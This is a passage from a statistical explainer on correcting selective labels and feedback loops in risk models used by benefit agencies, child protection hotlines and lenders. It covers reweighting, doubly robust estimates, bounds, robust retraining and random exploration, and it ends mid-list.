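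Suppose 20% of applications from each of two groups contain a mistake, and only mistakes covering two or more days are recorded as fraud. Parents in the first group usually claim single days, so only a tenth of their mistakes cover two or more days. Parents in the second group often claim whole weeks, and half of their mistakes cover two or more days. The recorded fraud rates would be 2% and 10%. A model trained on a random sample would learn that difference, and each new random sample would appear to confirm it.

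Court outcomes give a stricter definition of fraud, but they cover few cases. The agency investigated 5,520 suspected frauds involving this allowance in 2022 and referred 1,686 to the police. In 2023, prosecutors reported outcomes in 1,054 cases, including 166 convictions and 83 plea bargains. Those cases had passed through several rounds of selection, so a model trained on convictions would again have selective labels.

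### Unfair targeting without a known loop

Critics have faulted several other systems for whom they targeted, which is a separate question from whether the systems learned from their own selections. In the Dutch childcare benefit scandal, the tax authority wrongly suspected thousands of parents of fraud. It used a machine learning model, among other methods, to choose parents to investigate. Critics, including the Dutch data protection authority, objected that the model used income and whether someone was a Dutch national. Braun and colleagues say the extent of the model's role is unclear. The authorities abandoned the model after the scandal came to light. Using nationality to select people for investigation can be discriminatory even if the model never changes, and retraining could add to the harm.

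France's family benefit agency, CNAF, confirmed it had never audited its model for bias, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

Secrecy can make it impossible to tell whether a feedback loop exists. SyRI was a Dutch system that linked records from several public bodies and flagged people for possible fraud. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) describes the few risk indicators the government made public, such as two people who live together but report different addresses. A system built only from such fixed rules could target the same neighbourhoods for years without using its own results. But the government kept the risk model secret, even from the judges. In February 2020 the court in The Hague ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right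 to privacy.

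## Correcting the data by reweighting and bounds

In Rotterdam's pilot training data, half of the people had broken a rule, compared with about a quarter of a random sample. An agency without a random sample can still try to correct for how it chose its cases. If it can estimate how likely each case was to be labeled, it can give more weight to the labeled cases that were less likely to be labeled. If staff chose cases using facts missing from the records, the agency may only be able to estimate a range for the rate of rule-breaking.

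### Giving some labels more weight

Suppose a hotline receives 1,000 calls of each of two types. Staff investigate 800 type 1 calls and find harm in 160. They investigate 200 type 2 calls and find harm in 20. Among the investigated calls, the rate of harm is 180 / 1,000, or 18%. This overestimates the rate among all calls, because type 1 calls make up four-fifths of the investigated calls but only half of all calls.

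Inverse-probability weighting, or reweighting for short, counts each labeled case in inverse proportion to its chance of getting a label. An investigated type 1 call had an 80% chance, so it counts as 1/0.8 = 1.25 calls. A type 2 call had a 20% chance, so it counts as 5. The estimate for all calls is

(160/0.8 + 20/0.2) / 2,000 = (200 + 100) / 2,000 = 15%

The urn correction for police patrols works on the same principle, but it discards findings from heavily patrolled areas.

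A model that can fit each type separately will learn 20% for type 1 and 10% for type 2 with or without weights, because every call of a type has the same weight. Weights matter when an analyst wants an overall rate or a measure of accuracy, or when the model is too simple to fit each type separately.

The estimate becomes unstable when some calls have a small chance of being investigated. Suppose staff investigate only 10 of the type 2 calls, so each one stands for 100. If the true rate is still 10%, they will find no harm 35% of the time, and the overall estimate will be 10%. They will find one case 39% of the time, which gives the correct 15%, and two cases 19% of the time, which gives 20%. In the remaining 7% of samples, the estimate will be 25% or more. Analysts can cap the weights to make the estimate more stable, but this biases it. With a cap of 20, one harmful type 2 call moves the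 estimate by 1 percentage point instead of 5, but the average estimate falls from 15% to 11%.

If staff investigate no type 2 calls, the formula includes 0/0, which is undefined. Software that adds up only the labeled cases would return (160/0.8) / 2,000 = 10%, which treats every type 2 call as harmless.

Weights also don't correct for information missing from the records. In the earlier example of 1,000 calls with identical records, every investigated call gets the same weight, so the estimate stays at 16.7% although the true rate is 8.5%.

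### Combining weights with predictions

Analysts usually have to estimate the chance of an investigation from past decisions. If they estimate it at 40% for type 2 calls instead of 20%, the overall estimate falls from 15% to 12.5%. They could instead model the outcome, predict the risk for every call and average the predictions, but any error in that model directly affects the average.

A doubly robust estimate uses both. For each case, it starts with the prediction and corrects it where a label exists:

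m + (S/e) × (Y − m)

Here m is the predicted chance of the outcome, e is the estimated chance of a label, and Y is the label. S is 1 if the case has a label and 0 if it doesn't. The average over all cases is correct if either m or e is right. For the type 2 calls, which include 100 harmful ones, the arithmetic is as follows:

| Predicted risk (truth 10%) | Estimated chance of investigation (truth 20%) | Calculation | Estimated harmful calls |
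|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 50 + (20 − 10)/0.2 | 100 |
| 10% | 40% | 100 + (20 − 20)/0.4 | 100 |
| 5% | 40% | 50 + (20 − 10)/0.4 | 75 |

In the first row, the model predicts 10 harms among the 200 investigated calls, and staff find 20. Weighting the shortfall of 10 gives 50, which makes up for the low prediction. The formula still divides by e, so very small values of e remain a problem, and it doesn't protect against hidden information.

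### Risk if staff close the call

A different problem arises when an agency records everyone's outcomes but has changed some of them by helping. A model fitted to all the records predicts what happens under past decisions. Staff deciding whether to close a call instead need the counterfactual risk, which here means the chance of the outcome if they close it.

In *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2020) estimated this risk from more than 30,000 calls to the Allegheny County hotline. Their outcome was a new referral within six months, which the county can record whether or not staff investigated the call. Using this outcome avoids the problem of selective labels for placement but does not solve it.

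The counterfactual model learns only from closed calls and then scores all calls. In the doubly robust formula, S becomes 1 for a closed call and e becomes the chance that staff close it. The result is valid under these assumptions:

- Investigating one family does not change another family's outcome.
- The records contain everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome.
- Every kind of call has some chance of being closed.

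No test on the data can confirm the second assumption, but it is more plausible here than for the AFST because the data included the type of allegation and the screeners' own ratings of risk and danger. The concern with the third, positivity, is usually calls that staff never investigate, but here it is calls they always investigate. Coston and colleagues suggest leaving those out because staff don't need a score for them.

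This approach could stop the swings in the earlier example where an investigation cuts harm from 20% to 10%. A counterfactual model would keep scoring those cases at 20%, so staff would keep investigating them. But it would need recorded outcomes for at least a few recent cases that staff did not investigate.

The Allegheny study compared the counterfactual model with a standard one fitted to all the calls. The standard model scored better on a conventional test against recorded outcomes, and the two models scored about the same on a test of closed calls alone. On the doubly robust test, the counterfactual model scored better, and the standard one underestimated risk, mainly among families whom staff had investigated. The researchers also tried the tests on artificial data, where they knew the outcome under both decisions. The doubly robust test came closest to the truth, while the conventional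 test ranked the wrong model higher.

The correct answers are not known for the real calls, so Coston and colleagues also looked at what caseworkers did later. If each model flagged half of the calls, about the actual screen-in rate, the standard model would miss nearly 50% of the cases that led to foster placement, and the counterfactual model would miss 27%. The standard model's AUC for predicting placement was 0.48, slightly worse than guessing, and the counterfactual model's was 0.62.

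The results of these checks are consistent, but an AUC of 0.62 is still weak, and using placement as a check assumes that caseworkers judged risk well. A new referral is also an imperfect sign of harm, which is partly why Allegheny County dropped its referral model in 2018.

Ignoring the effect of help can also distort tests of fairness. Coston and colleagues imagine a school that tutors only boys, and where every tutored pupil passes. A model that perfectly predicts who would fail without a tutor will seem to raise more false alarms about boys, because the boys it flags are tutored and pass. Adjusting the model to remove this apparent bias would make it worse. In the Allegheny data, staff were more likely to investigate calls about Black children, and the conventional test made the counterfactual model look poorly calibrated by race. The doubly robust test showed that it was well calibrated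 for both groups.

### Facts that staff know but the model can't use

An agency sometimes has information that influenced a decision but can't or won't give it to the model. *Counterfactual Predictions under Runtime Confounding* (Coston, Kennedy and Chouldechova, 2021) gives the example of a recorded hotline call that the county's software could not analyse in real time. An agency might also refuse to use race as a predictor, even if race had influenced past decisions. Analysts often drop such information before training, which leaves the model with the same bias as if nobody had recorded it.

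The proposed method uses these facts only during training. Analysts fit a model that predicts the outcome from all the facts, using the cases that received the relevant decision. They use this model to predict the outcome for every case, then fit a second model to those predictions using only the permitted predictors. Staff see scores from the second model.

The 1,000 calls with identical records show why this works. If the county has noted which callers said something alarming, the first model estimates a 40% rate of harm for those 100 calls and 5% for the other 900. The second model doesn't have those notes as an input, so it learns the average over all 1,000 calls, 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 5% = 8.5%. This is the true rate, whereas ordinary training gave 16.7%. A doubly robust version replaces the first model's predictions with the corrected values from the formula above.

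The researchers tried this on more than 30,000 Allegheny calls, predicting whether a family would be offered services if staff investigated. They used race and the allegations in training but not in the final score. The average squared error was 0.290 with standard training, 0.249 with the two-stage method and 0.248 with the doubly robust version, so almost all of the improvement came from using race and the allegations in training. But even the lowest error was only slightly below 0.25, the error from forecasting 50% for every family.

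In simulations, the doubly robust version usually did best when the unusable facts strongly influenced decisions. When they had little influence, standard training did about as well, and sometimes better. The method can't recover anything that staff never wrote down, such as a caller's tone of voice.

### Using staff agreement where labels are missing

In 2018, De-Arteaga and colleagues proposed using staff decisions as evidence about calls that are never investigated. Analysts fit a model that predicts whether staff will investigate a call. If the predicted chance is below 5%, they add the uninvestigated call to the training data as harmless. They can then reweight the labeled calls to correct for the selection that remains.

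On the real Allegheny data from 2010 to 2014, this made no visible difference to overall accuracy in predicting placement. The model could predict few closures with enough confidence, so it added few new labels. The method helped much more on the altered data described earlier, where a model trained only on labeled calls had scored harmless calls too high. Adding the staff's decisions corrected those errors, which a test on labeled calls alone would have missed. But the researchers had built those data to make the staff's confident closures always right, so the result shows what the method can do when its main assumption is true.

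The later full study also addressed the problem that a confident prediction may reflect one person's habits, such as those of a screener who takes most of the night calls. De-Arteaga and colleagues calculated how much each prediction would change if one screener's past decisions counted slightly more. They treated staff as agreeing only when no small group dominated the prediction. The new method also used agreement in the other direction, labeling a call as risky when staff would almost certainly investigate it.

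This version had a clearer benefit on real calls. The 25% of investigated calls it scored highest included more families who received services and more allegations that investigators confirmed. It predicted foster placement about as well as a model trained on placements alone. Screeners had evidently been responding to risks that rarely end in a removal. However, the researchers could test the model only on investigated calls, so the result doesn't show whether staff were right about the calls they closed.

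Agreement is misleading when everyone shares the same bias. De-Arteaga and colleagues simulated 20 staff who decided which emergency patients needed priority, and measured AUC against the patients' true needs:

| Simulated staff | Model trained on outcomes only | Model that also learns from agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate for most patients, guessing for the rest | 0.796 | 0.858 |
| Half of the staff turn away every woman | 0.795 | 0.816 |
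| All staff turn away 80% of women who need priority | 0.795 | 0.807 |
| All staff turn away every woman | 0.795 | 0.602 |

The method worked until the bias was both universal and nearly absolute. In that case, learning from agreement widened the gap between how often the model selected women and men by 59 percentage points, compared with 10 to 21 points when the bias was more limited. An analyst can calculate this change without knowing anyone's true needs, so it can serve as a warning sign, though a large change could also mean that the staff had corrected a fault in the outcome data.

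Retraining adds a risk that these studies did not test, since their Allegheny data predate the AFST. If staff close a kind of call because of its score, their agreement is not independent judgement. Treating it as expertise would mean counting unchecked cases as harmless. In the earlier example, this pushed the estimate for type B calls further below the true rate in every round. An agency that wants to learn from staff agreement should use decisions made without a score. A safer option, which De-Arteaga and colleagues also describe, is to give no score where staff agree and leave those calls to them.

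### Comparing lenient and strict decision-makers

When staff disagree, their disagreement can reveal something about hidden information. Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) and Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), whose work De-Arteaga and colleagues summarise, used it to test predictions when some outcomes are missing and people know things the data leave out. The idea is easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose chance alone determines which of three screeners takes a call, and each receives 1,000:

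| Screener | Investigated | Harm found | Possible rate of harm in all 1,000 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigates least | 500 | 80 | 8%–58% |
| In between | 700 | 90 | 9%–39% |
| Investigates most | 900 | 98 | 9.8%–19.8% |

The lower end of each range is the value if all the closed calls were harmless, and the upper end is the value if none were. Since the three sets of calls differ only by chance, the narrowest range applies to all three.

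The pattern also allows a more exact estimate. Increasing investigations from 500 to 700 finds 10 more cases of harm, and increasing them to 900 finds another 8. If about 4% of the last 100 calls also involved harm, they would add 4 cases, and the rate would be 10.2%. This estimate holds only if the pattern continues beyond the most active screener.

The same data can be used to test a model. Of the 900 calls with known outcomes, the model drops the 400 it scores lowest. If the remaining 500 include 88 cases of harm, the model has done better than the strictest screener, who found 80 in the same number of investigations. The test works even if the screeners have information the model lacks. But it excludes the 100 calls that the most active screener closed, so it provides little information about them.

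Baron and colleagues applied a related comparison to more than 200,000 child protection allegations in Michigan from 2008 to 2019. The state hotline sends each call to the screener who has waited longest, so assignment within a shift is close to random. The researchers wanted to know how many children would face another investigation within six months if they stayed at home. They could observe this for every child except those placed in foster care. For each screener, they compared the share of children who were eventually placed with the rate of new investigations among the others. They then extended the trend across screeners to an imaginary one whose calls never led to a placement.

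That extension was short because only about 3.5% of investigated cases ended in placement. Even if nothing is known about the placed children, the rate among investigated cases can vary by only about 3.5 percentage points. By contrast, the range is 50 points wide for a hotline that closes half of its calls and uses placement as its label. The choice of outcome can therefore matter more than the choice of statistical method. In Michigan, accounting for the missing outcomes raised the measured racial gap in screening from 3.7 to 5 percentage points.

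The method assumes that screeners affect the later outcome only through placement. This assumption would fail if, for example, an investigation put a family in touch with support that made the children safer, or with professionals who reported the family again. Baron and colleagues tested and relaxed the assumption, and simple bounds gave similar results.

An agency would also need screeners who differ enough in leniency, and calls assigned to them almost at random. In Allegheny County, assignment depends on shifts, and different kinds of call arrive at different times, so analysts would have to compare screeners within the same shift. A default decision can remove this variation in leniency by pushing lenient and strict screeners towards the same choice.

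### Reporting a range

If staff don't differ enough for such a comparison, an analyst can report the full range of rates that fit the data. In the example from the section on selective labels, staff investigated 60% of calls with a certain record and found harm in 12% of those, which is 0.6 × 12% = 7.2% of all calls with that record. Harm could be present in none of the 40% that were closed, or in all of them, so the true rate must lie between 7.2% and 47.2%, a range too wide to be of much use.

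Limiting how different the closed calls can be makes it narrower. Mansouri (2026), in *Hidden Tails*, uses a limit on the odds, which are the chance that an outcome occurs divided by the chance that it doesn't. For cases with the same recorded facts, the odds among unlabeled cases can be at most Γ times as high, or as low, as among labeled ones. If p is the rate among labeled cases, the rate among unlabeled cases must lie between

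p / (p + Γ(1 − p)) and Γp / (1 − p + Γp)

For the hotline example, with p = 12%, this gives:

| Limit on the odds (Γ) | Rate among closed calls | Rate among all calls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no hidden information) | 12% | 12% |
| 2 | 6.4%–21.4% | 9.8%–15.8% |
| 3 | 4.3%–29.0% | 8.9%–18.8% |
| None | 0%–100% | 7.2%–47.2% |

An analyst has to justify Γ from outside knowledge, because it can't be estimated from the labeled data. It is easy to choose the wrong value. In the example where callers' stories made the labeled rate 16.7%, the rate among closed calls was 5.5%, which corresponds to a Γ of about 3.5. An analyst who chose 2 would report a minimum of 11.1% for all calls, above the true rate of 8.5%.

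Mansouri applies this limit to the size of a model's worst errors, such as its average error in the 5% of cases it predicts worst. In a simulation, the average width of the full interval fell from 0.614 to 0.147 when the sample grew from 1,000 to 100,000 cases. Missing labels accounted for 0.095 of the width regardless of sample size.

Mansouri ran a harder test on loans with known repayments, hiding about 55% of the outcomes in a way that matched a Γ of 3 and repeating this 20 times. The analysis had to identify which of two models had the smaller worst errors. When it assumed no hidden information, it gave an answer in all 120 comparisons and was wrong in 16. In the 60 comparisons on the worst 5% of cases, setting Γ to 3 gave 37 correct answers and left 23 undecided. An agency choosing between an old model and a new one might well prefer "undecided" to a confident mistake. However, the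 right Γ was known only because Mansouri had chosen it, and ranges based on a Γ below 2 never contained the true value.

Even a wide range can support a decision if one option is better throughout it. The October 2026 draft of *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* applies this idea to accuracy, measured by the share of wrong decisions, and fairness, measured by how similar two groups' selection rates are. Its test places no limit on the missing outcomes and checks whether any possible set of them would make the current yes-or-no rule one of the best available trade-offs. If none would, the paper constructs a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. That could settle a dispute about replacing a screening rule without agreement on a value for Γ. The draft does not yet apply the method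 to real data.

### Retraining for the worst case

The October 2026 paper by Valdrighi and colleagues brings ranges into the retraining itself. At each round, the model uses the ordinary prediction loss for labeled cases. For every unlabeled case, analysts specify a lower limit l and an upper limit u on the chance that the label is 1. The loss for that case is then

ℓ₀ + log(e^(lΔ) + e^(uΔ))

where ℓ₀ is the loss if the label is 0, and Δ is how much larger the loss would be if the label were 1. This expression is always higher than the expected loss for any chance between l and u. Minimising it steers the model away from predictions that would be disastrous if the missing labels turned out badly.

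In the earlier example with x = −1 and x = +1, ordinary retraining on labeled cases pushed the model's one adjustable number, θ, to its maximum of 5, although the best value was 0. If analysts know nothing about the missing labels and set l = 0 and u = 1, the total loss becomes 0.9 ln(1 + e^θ) + ln(1 + e^(−θ)), which is lowest at θ = 0.11. The model then predicts 53% for one kind of case and 47% for the other, instead of 99.3% and 0.7%.

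Valdrighi and colleagues prove that each robust retraining stays within a fixed distance of the model that complete labels would have produced. For logistic regression, that distance is at most

(R/γ) × share of cases without labels × average width of their ranges

R is the largest size of any case's predictors, and γ is the minimum curvature of the loss. If 40% of cases have no label, their ranges are 10 percentage points wide and R/γ is 2, the distance is at most 0.08. Errors can build up over repeated retraining, but they stay bounded if retraining with complete labels would settle on one model. If each retraining with complete labels halves the distance between any two models, the accumulated error is at most 0.08 / (1 − 0.5) = 0.16 in the long run. The proof does not show that the robust version settles on one model.

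The method narrows the ranges by using labels from earlier rounds and assuming that similar cases have similar risks. Suppose risk can change by at most 15 percentage points for each unit of distance between two cases' predictors. If labeled cases of one kind have a 10% rate, an unlabeled case half a unit away must have a risk between 2.5% and 17.5%.

The researchers tested this in a lending simulation with 100,000 applicants per round, in which getting a loan changed the borrower's later credit score. A strict threshold determined who got a loan, and only borrowers got a label. Over 400 rounds, the average range for rejected applicants narrowed to about 8 percentage points. Robust retraining stayed closest to the model trained with every label. A doubly robust method diverged, probably because the threshold gave rejected applicants no chance of a label.

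The simulation used the correct limit on how fast risk can change, which a real agency would have to guess. Setting the limit 50% too high raised the final distance from the fully labeled model from 0.212 to 0.282. Setting it 50% too low reduced the distance to 0.159, but the ranges were no longer guaranteed to contain the truth. Under a strict threshold, the right limit can't be estimated from labeled cases alone, so the researchers also ran a version that estimated it from a small set of applicants accepted at random.

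Correcting a hotline's data is harder than correcting the simulated lender's for two reasons. First, the lender's decisions depended only on recorded facts, so labeled applicants represented others with the same record. Screeners also respond to what callers say, which would shift the labeled rates and could put the true risk outside the calculated range. Second, where investigations prevent harm, a strict threshold violates the condition under which retraining stabilizes.

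### Methods, assumptions and failures

| Method | Main assumptions | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse-probability weighting | No hidden information; every kind of case has a known or well-estimated chance of a label | Very small chances make it unstable; a chance of zero makes it undefined |
| Doubly robust estimation | As above, but only one of the two models has to be right | Both models are wrong, staff use hidden information, or some cases never get a label |
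| Counterfactual risk of closing a call | Recorded facts explain the decision; outcomes exist for some closed calls of every kind | Staff always investigate some kinds of call, or the outcome is visible only after an investigation |
| Two-stage training with facts the final model can't use | Past records contain those facts | Staff relied on something nobody wrote down |
| Expert consistency | Near-unanimous decisions are correct | Staff share a strong bias, or agree because they follow a score |
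| Lenient-versus-strict comparison | Nearly random assignment; staff differ in how readily they investigate; the trend continues beyond the observed staff | Defaults make staff act alike, or screeners affect the outcome in other ways |
| Bounds on missing outcomes | A justified limit on how labeled and unlabeled cases differ, or no limit at all | The limit is too tight and excludes the truth, or too loose to support a decision |
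| Robust retraining | Valid ranges for missing labels; outcomes change gradually as the model changes | Hidden information makes the ranges wrong, or help starts abruptly at a threshold |

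## Random checks and other forms of exploration

To find out what happened in the calls it closed, an agency can investigate a random sample of them. Researchers call this exploration, which means selecting cases that the model or the staff would not have selected, to learn their outcomes.

In the earlier example of 1,000 calls with identical records, staff found 45 cases of harm in 270 investigations and missed another 40 among the 730 calls they closed. If the agency randomly selects and investigates 73 of the closed calls, one in ten, it should find about 4 cases of harm. Each selected call represents ten closed ones, so those 4 cases represent 40. The estimate for all 1,000 calls is then (45 + 40) / 1,000 = 8.5%, which is the true rate.

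Reweighting alone couldn't correct this example, because staff had acted on what callers said. In the lottery, every closed call has the same one-in-ten chance of being picked, regardless of what the caller said or what the screener thought of it. The 73 calls therefore differ from the other closed calls only by luck, and every kind of call has some chance of getting a label.

This works only if the agency runs the lottery strictly. It should hold the draw after staff have made their decisions, so that nobody closes a doubtful call hoping the lottery will pick it up. Staff also can't be allowed to skip drawn cases that look pointless, because their judgement would then again determine who gets a label. A lottery also can't reveal what investigators tend to overlook, as with Rotterdam's undeclared partners.

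### Apple tasting

Computer scientists call this problem "apple tasting". *Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021) traces the name to a toy problem about a packaging plant, where a learner has to recognise bad apples by sight but can discover an apple's quality only by tasting it. Fraud checks pose the same problem, since an office wants to leave honest transactions alone but has to investigate them to find out whether they were honest. *Apple Tasting* (2023) gives the example of a spam filter that receives feedback only on the emails it lets through.

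Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026), in *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*, formally define apple tasting as a problem in which the learner predicts 0 or 1 for each item and sees the true label only after predicting 1. At a hotline, predicting 1 means investigating, so the agency notices when an investigation was needless but not when it missed a case of harm.

Some exploration is worthwhile even if the agency cares only about making few mistakes. Suppose a hotline receives 10,000 calls of many kinds. All kinds are harmless except perhaps one, which keeps turning up. Investigating a call reveals only whether calls of the same kind are harmful.

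| Share of calls investigated at random | Needless investigations, at most | Harmful calls missed before the first discovery, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 9 |
| 1% | 100 | 99 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 999 |

The total of the two kinds of mistake is smallest when the share is about 1%, or one divided by the square root of the number of calls. With the share set this way, the total grows with the square root of the number of calls, so four times as many calls bring twice as many mistakes, and the mistake rate per call falls.

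Devale and colleagues review proofs that this is typical. If some rule in a known family of rules is always right, the best learner's total number of mistakes either stops growing, grows with the square root of the number of rounds, or grows in proportion to the number of rounds, depending on the family. A learner that never explores has no such guarantee, and the one studied by Jiang and colleagues could repeat the same mistake in every round. *Apple Tasting* credits earlier work by Helmbold and colleagues with a general method for converting an ordinary learner, which needs feedback on every item, into a randomised one that doesn't.

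The new result from Devale and colleagues applies when a learner can choose the order of the items, as a company does when deciding whom to interview. For some families of rules, the number of mistakes can then be kept from growing faster than the logarithm of the number of items. A benefit office with a full register of claimants could choose its order, but a hotline has to take calls as they come. The theory also gives both kinds of mistake equal weight, which few child protection agencies would do.

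### A fixed random share

The simplest design adds a lottery to the existing process:

1. Staff decide every call as usual.
2. A computer draws a fixed share of the closed calls, say 2%.
3. Investigators look into those calls without knowing that they came from the lottery.
4. The agency records each outcome together with the call's chance of selection.
5. When analysts retrain the model, each drawn call counts as 1 / 0.02 = 50 calls, and each call that staff screened in counts as one.

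Suppose the agency closes 10,000 calls a year, so that 2% means 200 investigations. If 6 of them show harm, the estimated rate is 3%, with a 95% margin of error of

1.96 × √(0.03 × 0.97 / 200) = 2.4 percentage points

The agency has therefore closed roughly 300 calls that involved harm, but the true number could easily be from 60 to 540. An exact calculation, which suits small counts better, gives a rate between 1.1% and 6.4%. Even if the 200 investigations had found no harm, a true rate of 1.5% would be plausible. Halving the margin of error takes about four times as many checks.

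The sample is much too small to show where the missed harm is. If the closed calls fall into ten equally common kinds, each kind gets about 20 checks. For a kind in which 3% of calls involve missed harm, there is a 54% chance that 20 checks find none. The difference between two groups with 100 checks each has a margin of error of nearly 5 percentage points.

Retraining on so few new labels also corrects the model slowly. In the earlier example of type B calls, the model's estimate was stuck at 8% although the true rate was 10%. A 2% lottery would add 20 labels per round, about 2 of them cases of harm. If analysts pool these labels with the 1,000 old cases, the estimate reaches only about 8.2% after five rounds.

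The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has long run random checks on a larger scale. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) describes its National Research Program, which audits about 15,000 tax returns a year, drawn at random within classes based on income and tax credits. The IRS uses these audits to estimate how much tax goes unpaid and to train a model that helps select returns for ordinary enforcement audits. Because it doesn't train the model on the enforcement audits, the results of the model's own selections never become training labels, which breaks the feedback loop more fully than any other system described so far.

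American benefit programmes have another reason to check at random, because the law requires many federal agencies to estimate their improper payments. Guidance from 2018 specified a margin of error of 3 percentage points or less at 95% confidence, which the 200 checks above would meet. Guidance from 2021 gave programmes more discretion.

### Families who have done nothing wrong

In the hotline example, 194 of the 200 investigations find no harm. Critics of the IRS programme object that random audits place a similar burden on honest taxpayers, and the number of these audits has been falling. But an audit takes up a taxpayer's time and causes worry, whereas a child protection investigation can frighten children and carries the threat of removal, so a practice that is acceptable in tax may not be acceptable in child protection.

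The visit also leaves an entry in the family's file. The agency can at least label random checks and exclude them from the predictors, so that being selected at random doesn't raise a family's score at the next call.

The argument for random checks rests on the 300 or so children whose calls the agency closes each year. Without the checks, the agency doesn't know whether that number is 30 or 1,000, and later versions of the model are unlikely to find these children. They are the ones harmed if the agency doesn't explore, although nobody can identify them in advance.

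The law limits where an agency can use a lottery. Pennsylvania requires investigation of some calls, so a lottery could apply only to the discretionary ones, where staff already decide whether to investigate. The agency would have to exclude any call it closed because the allegation, even if true, fell outside its legal authority. Selecting families whom nobody has reported would be much harder to justify, because there would be no allegation to investigate.

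Asking for consent would respect families more but make the estimated rate of harm less certain. Suppose 120 of the 200 families agree and investigators find harm in 4 of them. The rate across all 200 is 2% if there was no harm in the 80 families who refused, and 42% if there was harm in all of them. The agency would again be missing labels, this time for families who chose not to take part. If it treats a refusal as grounds for a compulsory investigation, consent means little. In the United States, caseworkers generally need consent, a court order or an emergency to enter a home, and random selection provides none of these.

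Random decisions can also give two people with the same record different outcomes, which Lee, Padh and colleagues (2026) warn in *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* might breach European non-discrimination law in some circumstances. A policy that benefits a group in the long run may still harm individuals while the system is learning, and the agency could be liable for that harm. Lee and colleagues leave the legal question open. They also cite research suggesting that people's views of a random procedure depend partly on how familiar it is, so a public draw might be easier to defend than a random number generated by software.

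A uniform lottery gives everyone in the pool the same chance of being selected. Strict thresholds have their own equal-treatment problem. With a 10% threshold, a family scored at 10.1% is investigated and a family scored at 9.9% isn't, although the model's scores aren't precise enough to reliably distinguish the two.

### Random decisions near the threshold

That last point suggests exploring mainly in borderline cases. A different screener might well have investigated those families anyway, so investigating them at random departs less from normal practice.

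Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, studied a simulated bank that makes a profit if borrowers repay at least 70% of its loans. The bank first lends only to people above a cutoff credit score. It then fits a model to 10,000 simulated scores and the repayments it observed, and lends to anyone whose predicted chance of repayment is above 70%. When the first cutoff was 650 or higher, the resulting decisions were essentially useless, however much data the bank collected. More lenient first cutoffs could lead to nearly optimal decisions.

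They also prove that a bank can get stuck permanently. Suppose its first rule is stricter than the best one, and its learning method changes the rule only after errors in the training data. If the model makes no errors about the people who got loans, the bank keeps rejecting the same kinds of applicants and never reaches the best rule.

The remedy is to give every kind of applicant some chance above zero. Kilbertus and colleagues propose a "semi-logistic" rule, which works as follows at a hotline if z is a family's score measured from the threshold:

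1. If z is 0 or more, investigate.
2. If z is below 0, investigate with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).
3. Weight each outcome by one over the probability that applied to it.

A family just below the threshold has nearly a 50% chance of an investigation. The chance falls to 27% at z = −1, 12% at −2 and 1.8% at −4. This could add a great many investigations, so an agency would probably want a steeper curve.

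To test the rule, the researchers used records of offenders in Broward County, Florida, and simulated repeated decisions about whom to release, with rearrests visible only for people who were released. A fixed threshold did slightly better at first, but the random rules then overtook it, and after about 100 of the 200 steps they had made up for their early mistakes. They also kept the release rates of white and other offenders closer together. But the simulation treated the records as complete, although earlier release decisions had probably shaped them too. Lee and colleagues add that the random rules didn't pull ahead until about step 50, so an agency that retrains once a year would have to wait a long time for the benefit.

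The results on learning apply to hotlines, but the ethics are different. Exploration by a bank gives people loans they would otherwise have been refused, while exploration by a hotline subjects families to investigations they would otherwise have avoided.

Under the semi-logistic rule, staff never close a high-scoring call at random. In the earlier example where an investigation cuts harm from 20% to 10%, closing 100 such calls by lottery would lead to about 10 more cases of harm. Kilbertus and colleagues similarly reject releasing defendants by a coin flip. But an agency that investigates every high-scoring call can't tell how much good its investigations do. Services with too few places can learn this more easily by using a lottery. If a job office has 400 places for 500 people with similar needs, 100 will go without in any case, so choosing by lottery doesn't reduce the number of people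 who get help.

*Adaptive bounded exploration and intermediate actions for data debiasing* (Yang, Liu and Naghizadeh, 2025) limits exploration further. Its lender accepts everyone above the threshold, accepts some people at random in a band just below it, and rejects everyone below the band. After each batch, the lender checks whether scores within the band are distributed as its model predicted and shifts the model if they aren't. Yang and colleagues prove that this eventually corrects the model's estimates, but the proof assumes that the distribution of scores has a single peak and a known shape, so the lender only has to learn its position.

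In their simulations, exploring at any score corrected the estimates faster and led to fewer wrong decisions. Exploring only within the band did better when mistakes about people further below the threshold counted more. On US census data, the method corrected most of the estimates, but one group's estimate remained inaccurate because the group had only 1,080 relevant cases.

Whether a band makes sense at a hotline depends on where the missed harm is. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 closed calls are near the threshold and 6% of them involve harm. The other 8,000 have a rate of 2.25%, which makes 3% overall. The agency can spend its 200 checks in different ways:

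| Design | Checks near the threshold | Checks elsewhere | Harm found, on average | Margin on the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same chance for every closed call | 40 | 160 | 6 cases | 2.4 points |
| Half in each group | 100 | 100 | 8 cases | 2.5 points |
| Near the threshold only | 200 | 0 | 12 cases | No estimate without further assumptions |

Checking only near the threshold finds the most harm and troubles the fewest innocent families. But 180 of the 300 harmful calls are elsewhere, and the agency would never check them. Splitting the checks is a good compromise here, because it finds more harm than a uniform lottery with almost the same precision.

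### More checks where the model is uncertain

Another approach is to check the kinds of family the agency has little data on. Suppose two kinds of family both have an estimated risk of 6%, one based on 5,000 past cases and the other on 50, and staff investigate when the estimate reaches 10%. The 95% range for the first kind goes up to only 6.7%. For the second kind, perhaps families who recently moved to the county, it goes up to 12.6%. The second kind's true risk might be above the threshold, so checking one of those families is more informative.

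Lee and colleagues compared five methods, including this one, on simulated loan applications over ten quarters:

- **No exploration:** the lender follows its model's predictions.
- **Naive exploration:** it also lends to a random selection of applicants between a clear "yes" and a clear "no".
- **Weighted exploration:** it favours applicants in that range who seem more likely to repay.
- **Uncertainty-aware exploration:** it draws only from applicants whose 95% range includes the threshold.
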